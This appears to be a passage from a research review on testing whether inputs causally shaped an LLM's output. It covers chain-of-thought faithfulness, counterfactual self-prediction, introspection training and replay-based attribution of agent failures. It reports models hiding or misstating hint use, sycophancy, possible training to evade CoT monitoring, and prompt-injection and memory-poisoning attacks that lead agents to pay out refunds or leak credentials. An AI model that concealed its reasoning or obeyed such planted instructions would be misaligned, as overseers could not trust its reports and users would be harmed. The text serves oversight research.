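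For all 15 models, this rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. It was also lower for raw material than for summaries. Telling models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. For seven models, it narrowed the gap between tools and messages in how often they followed the preference without saying so. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they also acknowledged the user's message less often.

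Coincidence may explain part of this result. Every scenario appeared with each of two opposite preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the user half the time. The measured agreement rates were between 43% and 58%, and were lowest for raw tool results. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had no firm view without the information, which reduces the problem. But if tool results influenced fewer answers, the reasoning would also mention them less often.

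### Irrelevant text that shortens the reasoning

A source can also affect how long a model keeps checking its work. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems. The average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash had solved an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, though its accuracy hardly changed.

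The researchers read the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, and found only brief remarks that the plays were irrelevant to the problem. To find out what had changed, they deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and had the model rewrite them. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens in 21% of cases without the plays and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of them. The earlier reasoning was the same in both conditions, so the added text directly made the model more likely to stop checking.

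Comparing the wording or meaning of the plays and the reasoning would never reveal this influence. Replacing the plays with neutral text could miss it too, because the amount of text seems to matter more than its content. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was 11,876 tokens long with the plays, 11,055 when the researchers replaced them with mathematical proofs, and 24,180 with no added text. To find an effect of this kind, the manager would therefore have to delete a long review as well as replace it.

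### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Even when the reasoning mentions a source, the mention may come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. After that, the model's answer generally stayed the same. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the later text was rechecking, with phrases that sounded like doubt.

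The researchers also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. The model was more likely to keep its answer in the second set of runs anyway, because these retained the correct early reasoning, while the first set had no later text in which the model could recover. When the researchers altered half the numbers after the boundary, 28% of answers changed, so the model does not entirely ignore that text.

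The finding that later steps change nothing also follows partly from how the boundary is defined. The boundary is the jump to the *final* answer, so if a model rechecks its work and changes its answer, the boundary falls after the change. The boundary also doesn't show when the outcome became likely. In the base-16 number example from *Thought Anchors*, one sentence made the right answer much more likely before the model could state it.

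### High scores on spaces and punctuation

Looking inside the model can reveal influence that the reasoning omits, but that influence may appear in unexpected places. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) asked two models whether the author of a story was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user said they thought the author was. The researchers held each response fixed and compared the next-token probabilities with and without this suggestion. They then trained a small add-on to reproduce the difference by editing the model's internal values, and scored how much the edit at each token contributed.

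Many of the highest scores fell on spaces, line breaks, punctuation and the words of the question. For Gemma 4 E4B, 29.5% of indents were among the top 5% of tokens by score. To check this without the add-on, the researchers copied the original model's internal values at these tokens from one condition to the other. This reproduced only 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for a DeepSeek model, though that was several times as much as copying the values at random tokens.

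A line break with a high score passes on influence that began in earlier text. The model's internal values at the line break carry information from that text, much as the opening of a report can carry a review's influence to the conclusion. The question came right after the suggestion in the prompt, so it was well placed to carry the suggestion's influence. An investigator who reads only the highlighted words could easily miss the sentence that started the effect.

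The researchers found explicit acknowledgement of the suggestion in at least 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 of 500 from the DeepSeek model. These figures include responses whose verdict the suggestion did not change, so they are not acknowledgement rates in Young's sense.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Some researchers expect written reasoning to be more revealing on harder tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a model can do only a limited number of successive steps internally, so a long calculation must pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On this view, models often don't mention the hints in hint tests because a hint like "the answer is A" is easy to use without writing anything about it.

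In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR tested this with harder clues. It gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts and whose whole-number answers they were unlikely to guess. One clue was an email exchange that gave the answer as the solution to a brainteaser plus four. In 21,272 runs with clues that models could not work out without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps used to solve it.

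Under that standard, reasoning can count as faithful even if it misstates its source. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in its relaxed sense because the reasoning includes the steps of the calculation. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, reasoning was not reliably faithful even for complex clues. The false account of the clue's origin is a serious failure if the goal is to trace an answer to its source. However, an investigator who has the clue can still match it to the calculation, which is distinctive enough to be good evidence of copying.

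METR also had a model read the reasoning and decide whether the answer came from a clue. It was right in 99.3% of runs that used a clue and 96.2% of runs that did not. But the runs with clues involved problems too hard for the model that wrote the reasoning to solve alone, so a missing derivation could reveal that it had used the clue. The same check would not work for a choice between suppliers, which doesn't require a derivation.

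Dhoot's results on newer models also support the optimistic view. When a hint required a calculation, models silently followed it at most 5 percentage points more often than they chose the same option without a hint. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable or unwilling to use the hint. Models also differ in which hints they can work out without writing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do this for hints based on multiplying large numbers, while most of the others could not. Even when models could work out a hint silently, they usually wrote out the steps, but Dhoot warns that they could stop doing this if developers trained them to evade monitoring.

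The thyroid experiment shows a limit of the argument, because the model needed written reasoning to reach the diagnosis but no separate steps to process the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed up to the point where the answer had settled, then inserted the missing fact. The direct effect measured this way was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention that influence. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become reliable only when the model needs many consecutive steps to process the source itself.

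By that standard, the fire at Harrow's warehouse is unlikely to appear in the reasoning, because a model can tell that it is bad news without calculating anything. If a reviewer had instead listed forty order and delivery dates, and the assistant had used them to work out how often Northgate was late, the reasoning would probably include the calculation.

### Mention, silence and denial

A mention of a source is weaker evidence of influence if the model also often mentions sources that made no difference. Hint tests don't measure how often this happens, because they keep only the cases in which the answer switched. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by calling every fact influential. If the assistant begins by summarising all five reviews, its mention of the fire is almost no evidence of influence. The mention is stronger evidence if a later step uses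 the fire to rule out Harrow. The manager can test that step by cutting the reasoning just before it and making the assistant answer immediately. If the assistant already chooses Northgate, the step probably did not decide the choice, although the review may have affected the earlier reasoning without being mentioned.

If the written reasoning does not use a source, that is only weak evidence that the source had no influence, unless using it would take several written steps. Suppose the manager thinks the fourth review is equally likely to have mattered or not. Suppose also that the reasoning uses an influential review 70% of the time, close to Young's average, and a review with no influence 10% of the time. If the reasoning does not use the fourth review, the probability that it mattered falls from 50% to 25%. If the rate for influential reviews is instead 35.5%, the lowest in the table,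 the probability falls only to 42%.

None of these studies measured how often a model is right when it explicitly denies that an input influenced it. The closest evidence is the reasoning that dismissed Shakespeare's plays as irrelevant. Their subject was indeed irrelevant, but the reasoning did not reveal that including the plays had shortened the model's checking. If the assistant writes that the fire has no bearing on its choice, the manager learns that it processed the fourth review. The manager should treat the denial as no better evidence than silence that the review had no influence, and still has to run the assistant without the review to find out.

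## Asking a model instead of running the test

The manager could ask the assistant whether it would still have recommended Northgate without the fourth review. The manager could also give the reviews and the reply to another model and ask it the same question, much as NeuroTaint does with its judge prompt for tool calls. Either way, one short answer replaces about forty runs. The answer is a prediction of what those runs would show, so researchers can score it by doing the runs.

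### Predictions scored against real edits

Most tests of such predictions plant a hint in the prompt, so the likely cause is known beforehand. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues (August 2026) look for causes that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works as follows:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
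2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question for detecting the behaviour in a single answer, and this question then stays fixed.
3. The investigator tests possible causes by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. After each edit, the model under study answers 30 more times, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
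4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

An investigation costs one to two dollars, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained an animation script containing a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so with the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, treating max as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. Renaming only one of them also removed most of the errors, so the mistake depended on the two names together. Even with a comment explaining what the parameters did, Gemma was wrong 73% of the time.

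Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. They drop everything in between, along with claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and effects that did not reproduce. Half of the claims they start from are true.

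Leaving out differences between 15 and 50 points makes the labels more reliable, because with 30 answers per condition the measured difference can be off by as much as 25 points. But it also removes moderate effects. CHIVE would have left out both the third and fourth reviews, which changed the rate of Northgate recommendations by 25 and 40 points. The scores that follow therefore come from fairly clear cases.

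### What another model can predict from the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript and a claim, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a yes/no cutoff, Opus was right on about 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. Each claim also told the models the behaviour's original rate, measured over 30 runs, which the manager doesn't have.

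The researchers then let the predictor use tools that read Gemma's *activations*, the internal values it computes for each token. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about these values. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools helped. Opus scored between 0.808 and 0.812 with them and 0.814 without, and Gemini's score fell to 0.65 with the natural-language autoencoder.

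The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom how the two were connected. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in three. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch and filled in the name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value of an unrelated tool. Because the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, Opus lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

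This result is about explaining ordinary behaviour. The same kinds of tool have also helped investigators find habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those habits tend to show up as concepts absent from the prompt. In the Northgate case, the fire is in the prompt, and the manager wants to know whether it affected the output.

### Asking the model which edit would change its answer

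The manager could ask the assistant what would have to be different for it to recommend Harrow, instead of proposing an edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven models questions like this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. The researchers ran the models on every possible combination of facts, so they knew exactly which edits would change each prediction.

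When the models were free to propose any edit, nearly all their edits changed the prediction, including 97% of those on the income questions. But most were far larger than necessary. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house allowed, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, only 36% of the edits on the income questions changed the prediction. On average across all the tasks, the models found the smallest working edit 2.9% of the time without this instruction and 14.9% with it.

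For Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed edits on the income questions also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt, so unstable predictions do not explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues read 30 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found that the model wrote about the decision boundary as if it were another model's. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

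*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for large models. Ten models classified film reviews and judged whether one statement followed from another, then tried to reverse their own answers by editing each text. On film reviews, the edits reversed the answer 4% of the time for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 89% for one with 70 billion. Across the study, each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

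However, a model can write an edit that changes its own answer without having any self-knowledge. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse almost any reader's verdict on a review, and adding floors and bathrooms would raise almost anyone's estimate of a house's price. The larger models may just be better at writing a convincing opposite. To show that the edits reflect something particular to one model, researchers would have to find that the edits reverse that model's answers more often than other models' answers.

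Kalyvas and colleagues also had models name the decisive words before editing. The models then more often edited words that human annotators had marked as important, but the edits worked about as often as before (63% of the time on average, compared with 62%). So if a model names words that look right to a person, that is only weak evidence that those words drove its answer.

### Whether an explanation helps someone else predict

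An explanation can also be tested by giving it to someone who has to predict the model's next answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. In one pair, for example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer, and five other models predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two details. The researchers compare the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation:

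normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 0.25. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

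Ordinary models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help any of five predictors on CHIVE's cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks account for the difference, because a short list of facts about a patient offers only a few possible reasons for a model's behaviour, while a long conversation offers many.

An explanation may raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes/no answers to follow-up questions. When people saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped AI judges much more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, but part of that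 gain may come from judges answering when they would otherwise have declined. The judges also matched the people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so their gains don't reliably show how much an explanation would help the manager.

### Training a model to predict its own changes

Standard training does little to teach a model how it would answer an edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained two Qwen models on CHIVE's claims about each model's own behaviour, using about 37,000 claims for one and 40,000 for the other. After each transcript, the model had to predict, yes or no, whether a certain edit would change what it did. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8. The same was true on transcripts from an automated auditing tool that had supplied none of the training data.

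The training also carried over to planted hints, which were not in the training data either. The table shows how often each judge answered that removing the hint would change the model's answer, first for cases where it would and then for cases where it would not.

| Model that answered | Judge | User's opinion: yes when it mattered | User's opinion: yes when it did not | Exam hint: yes when it mattered | Exam hint: yes when it did not |
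|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to nearly every question and the large one answered no. If the manager's assistant behaved like either of them, its answer about the fourth review would reflect that tendency, not whether the review shaped its output. Even after training, the large model seldom answered yes, though its AUROC shows that it ranked the cases better than these figures suggest. A lower cutoff for "yes" would find more of the real influences.

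Training the models to explain their behaviour in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they named specific causes that were often wrong, which misled strong predictors.

#### When training changes the behaviour it describes

Training also alters the model, so the records it learns from may no longer describe what it does. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Introspective Coupling*, using Qwen3-8B. They recorded how its answers changed when they removed a hint, then trained it to predict those changes. A penalty for departing from its original answers kept its behaviour from drifting far, but some answers still changed. The researchers then compared its predictions with both its recorded behaviour and its new behaviour.

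The predictions matched the old behaviour 78.5% of the time and the new behaviour about 88% of the time. Where the two behaviours differed, the model's predictions favoured the new one in 79% of cases, an effect the researchers call *introspective coupling*. The figure was 82% for moral judgements, where they removed an instruction, and 63% for refusals, where they removed a description of the user. Without training, the model predicted only 14% to 18% of the changes correctly.

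When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and the effect disappeared. In another experiment, they varied the share of training records that agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared at 70% agreement but not at 60%. But it also appeared when all the records came from a Llama model, and those records agreed with Qwen's original ones on only 53% of examples. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully explain when coupling occurs.

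### Privileged access or a good guess

A correct prediction does not show that a model has any special knowledge of itself. Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing one's own mental states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but other people must infer from what you do or say. The paper also describes a model that could identify its own sampling temperature from a sentence it had just written. Another model given the same prompt and sentence did equally well, so the ability required no privileged access.

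The usual test trains a model and a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it may be using information that is not in the records. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found such an advantage, including for predicting the effect of removing part of the input. But Karvonen and colleagues used the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on CHIVE's claims and found no advantage in either direction. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may need more training to appear on such varied behaviour.

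*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a large advantage. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role to answer questions about what the assistant had done, such as whether it had shifted its answer to please the user. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant itself and 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript. Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Both did worse than the outside model without that training, so something other than a lack of access probably lowered their scores. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is a more cautious estimate of the advantage, and part of it may come from the observer's training.

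Guo and colleagues have better evidence, because their model would have predicted its old behaviour if it had been imitating the training records. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the changed model's behaviour, and it predicted that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the changed model did. When they copied activations between runs, the changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its prediction (a correlation of 0.89). This suggests that the answer and the prediction partly share a mechanism, at least in a model trained on a single kind of hint.

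Even a real advantage may not come from introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could simulate its answer to the edited prompt without examining how it reached the original one. The model might also recall facts about its own habits that it stored during training. A good simulation would be enough for the manager, who wants to know what a rerun would show. But a one-word prediction may miss influence that builds up over a long report.

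Asking about implausible causes is the best way to separate self-knowledge from a good guess. If the assistant answers that the fire at Harrow's warehouse mattered, it may only be giving the answer anyone would expect. CHIVE found a less obvious cause in the model that justified choosing *Phineas and Ferb* by its popularity: the choice depended mainly on the show's place in a list. The model chose the show in all 30 answers when it was listed first and in 4 of 30 when it was listed last. If a model reported such a cause for its own choices more reliably than other models with the same transcript and training, that would be good evidence of privileged access.

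### When a judged answer can replace a run

For a single decision, the manager should run the test, because forty runs take little compute and even the best judges often make mistakes. A model can still help choose what to test. Karvonen and colleagues described four published cases of odd behaviour to two Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The manager could ask a model for the three inputs most likely to have mattered, then remove those first.

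Judged answers are more useful for large archives. Suppose a company has 1,000 past recommendations, each based on several reviews, and wants to know how many depended on the most negative review. At forty runs each, testing them all would take 40,000 runs. Instead, a judge can assess all 1,000, and the company can run the test only on a random sample of the yes answers and a random sample of the no answers.

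Suppose the judge answers yes for 230 cases and no for 770, and the company tests 50 of each. The recommendation depended on the review in 32 of the 50 "yes" cases (64%) and 4 of the 50 "no" cases (8%). The estimated total is 230 × 0.64 + 770 × 0.08, or about 209. This is close to the judge's count of 230 only because about 83 false alarms nearly cancel out 62 misses. The number of misses is also very uncertain, because the true share of "no" cases that depended on the review could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, or between 25 and 145 cases. Any further runs should therefore go to cases where the judge answered no.

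The company should define "depended" beforehand, for example as a change of at least 30 percentage points, and run borderline cases more times. It should keep these cases, which CHIVE drops, because the archive contains them and the judge has to assess them too.

A judge's record on a benchmark can't replace this sample, partly because influential inputs are usually rarer in practice than in benchmarks. Opus found 75% of the exam hints that influenced Qwen3-8B and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not. With those rates, 88% of a judge's "yes" answers are right if half of all inputs matter, but only 28% are right if one in twenty does. A judge's error rates also vary with the model it assesses. Opus found 67% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed Qwen3-8B's answer, but only 32% for the larger Qwen model.

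If the judge gives probabilities, the company can use the sample to check whether they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the cases rated at 70% turn out to be real. The *Brier score* measures the errors:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the recommendation depended on the review and 0 if it did not. A perfect judge scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used a Brier score as a reward in part of the observer's training, but its outcome was the rate measured over repeated runs. If the recommendation depended on the review in only 60% of the cases that a judge rates at 90%, the company can treat that judge's 90% as 60%. A judge with a high AUROC can still need this correction,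 because AUROC depends only on how the judge ranks the cases.

Nobody can run the test if the provider has withdrawn the model. The company can then calibrate the judge on a similar model that still runs, but the two Qwen models show how far off the result could be. If the judge flagged 23% of the archive, its error rates on Qwen3-8B's exam hints would imply that 20% of the recommendations depended on the review. Its error rates on the larger model's responses to users' opinions would imply 69%.

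## Runs with many steps, tools and memory

Suppose the purchasing manager lets the assistant handle the whole purchase. It searches for suppliers, reads the reviews, looks up prices, runs a credit check on each firm and takes notes. At step 24 it sends an order to Northgate. The credit check on Harrow came back at step 6, and the result may still be in the assistant's notes, its saved memory or a supplier database it updated. Labels like NeuroTaint's can show that the result may have reached the order, even across sessions, but not that the order depended on it.

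The manager could run the whole purchase again without the credit check, but two long runs often differ for reasons unrelated to the check. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues reran 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They changed nothing and set the temperature to zero, yet the same failure recurred in only 68% of attempts. When they reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. Once two runs diverge, they also face different situations. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested this in web agents by removing the first action an agent had chosen and letting the agent continue. At the next step, the edited and original runs chose the same action in only 28.1% of cases, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words.

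Investigators use *replay*, which restores a run to an earlier point and continues it from there, with or without a change. Luan and colleagues' system, SymTrace, records every request the agents send to a model or a tool, along with the reply. To replay a run, it restarts the agents' software and answers each request that matches the recorded one with the recorded reply. At the chosen step, it switches to the live model and tools. This reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts. It outperformed a full rerun by 10 percentage points when it reused two or three recorded events, and by 26 points when it reused at least nine. After the switch, conditions outside the system can still differ from those in the original run. In one case, Wikipedia's server refused a replayed request that it had originally answered.

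Testing whether an input shaped a single decision does not require continuing the run. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test that holds everything before the decision fixed, edits only what the model reads at that point, and compares several samples of the next action. This takes little computation but misses any influence that appears later.

### Changing one step and running forward

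Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and on chance. Each action depends on everything the agent has read so far, each tool result depends on the action, and the outcome depends on the whole run. The method works as follows:

1. The software records the exact state behind each decision: the instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The user supplies a rule for scoring the outcome, such as 1 if the agent issued a refund it should have refused and 0 otherwise.
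2. The software restores the state at one step and keeps all earlier actions and results as they were.
3. It makes one of five changes. It can have the agent choose that step's action again, force a particular action, replace the tool result, edit the history, or swap the model from there on.
4. The agent continues many times under the same policy, meaning the same model with the same settings (unless the swap of model is the change).
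5. The software compares the share of bad outcomes with the observed run and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

To find the step responsible for a failure, the software has the agent choose again at each step. But an agent that chooses step 2 again also chooses steps 3, 4 and 5 again, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah's *point-of-commitment rule* therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome, judged by whether the interval for the effect excludes zero. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to pay, makes the payment and then sends the customer a friendly reply. The rule picks the decision to pay, because once the agent reaches the refund tool call, choosing again no longer prevents the failure.

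Small effects take more runs to detect, so the rule may select a later step simply because the investigator ran more continuations. The investigator should therefore decide beforehand how large an effect must be to count.

Some failures happen only when two steps go wrong. For these, Shah estimates Shapley values by holding some steps at their recorded actions while the agent chooses the others again. One test uses an artificial three-step run that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. Shah's figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when chosen again. The run always fails if both steps keep their recorded actions and fails 9% of the time if neither does, so the Shapley values divide a difference of 0.91 among the steps. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Testing one step at a time overcounts, because choosing the first step again means the second is chosen again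 too, which lowers the failure rate by 0.91, and choosing only the second again lowers it by 0.70, for a total of 1.61.

In a second artificial run, the method correctly picked out the decisive middle step. These two tests confirm that the estimators work when the causes are built in, but they provide little evidence about real agents, whose runs are longer and whose causes are unknown. Shah also used simulated tools, since replaying a real refund would send real money.

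### What a reader of the log can find

Having a model read the log takes one run instead of the many that replay needs. Shah argues against this method because the best judges name the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of annotated failures from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). *DoVer* (2025) reports about 20% with GPT-5 and better prompts. Longer runs are no easier to diagnose. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods named the exact step in 13.2% of these runs, and the researchers' own method did so in 24.1%.

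All these figures measure agreement with an annotator, who may have marked a step that made no difference. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each. For 66% of the labels from four AI judges, the chance of success did not fall at the labelled step. The judges named the decisive step in only 7 of their 188 answers.

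High scores can be just as misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, agrees with the labels 67% to 96% of the time in the collections they examined. On failures where replay can confirm the decisive step, the same rule does about as well as chance. Only 66 of the 596 failures in their own collection had a decisive step that replay could confirm. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal, so there was no single action to blame.

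The wording of planted errors can also help judges find them. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied 311 runs of a game-playing agent, each with one planted error. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately found all of them, because the planted steps were worded differently from the others. A judge could therefore score well without checking any step against the rest of the run.

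### The same state with a different history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a standard for claims that an agent acted as it did because of something in its history. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the respect the claim names. A method that estimates such effects without a replay for every case is acceptable if researchers have validated it against real replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of edit:

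- repairing an error in the history, to test whether the error did the damage
- keeping the text identical but attributing it to someone else, such as a tool instead of the model itself
- substituting harmless text with the same length and number of turns, to test whether length alone matters
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a summary that was not there before

The apparent source of a text can greatly affect how a model responds to it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, reports that the model explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same claim was moved from its own thoughts to a user, tool or memory.

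The restored state also has to fit the edited history. Suppose the assistant reacted to Harrow's credit report by blocking the firm in the supplier database at step 9. If the manager restores step 23, edits only the report and the assistant still orders from Northgate, the block may be why. That test measures the report's direct effect on the last decision. To measure its total effect, the manager has to restore the run to just before the report arrived.

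To see how often researchers meet such a standard, Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers on why agents fail. The first coder counted 22 papers that changed the history or state partway through a run, and the second counted 13. The first found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the second found three. These counts are rough because the coders worked from summaries. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also looked at methods that do intervene, including Shah's, and found none that reported a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs.

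A collection of attacks on agents illustrates how counting without intervening can mislead. Replies from online services carried the attack in 84.9% of the unsafe actions, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the tasks, so the first figure alone doesn't show that agents trust such replies too much. After adjustment for the kind of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference either way.

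The same test works on an agent's saved memories. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent to the point just before an action and has a model rewrite one retrieved memory, removing the suspect instruction but keeping the harmless facts. The agent then continues with and without the rewrite, under the same settings and random seed. In the paper's example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but has no effect, and another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the routine-looking one stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials. Running a separate continuation for each memory takes too long while a user waits, so *DriftGuard* trains a separate model to predict the results.

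### Subtracting the second chance

A restored agent gets a second chance, and it may do better for no other reason. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, remove this effect with a *paired placebo*. Their benchmark gives a model the log of a failed run in a simulated online shop's back office. The model names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step and carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues five times. The software then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is

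causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The test covered 62 failures and 13 diagnosing models. When the software replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures. Subtracting the placebo result brought its score to −0.6 points. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8% and a causal repair of 51.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple tests.

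The placebo has to start at the same step as the replacement, because the chance of recovery varies along a run. In one 44-step run, the agent issued a series of refunds and then, at step 43, sent a customer an email that failed the final check. The diagnosing models proposed different repairs:

| Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
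| Step 43: a different email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

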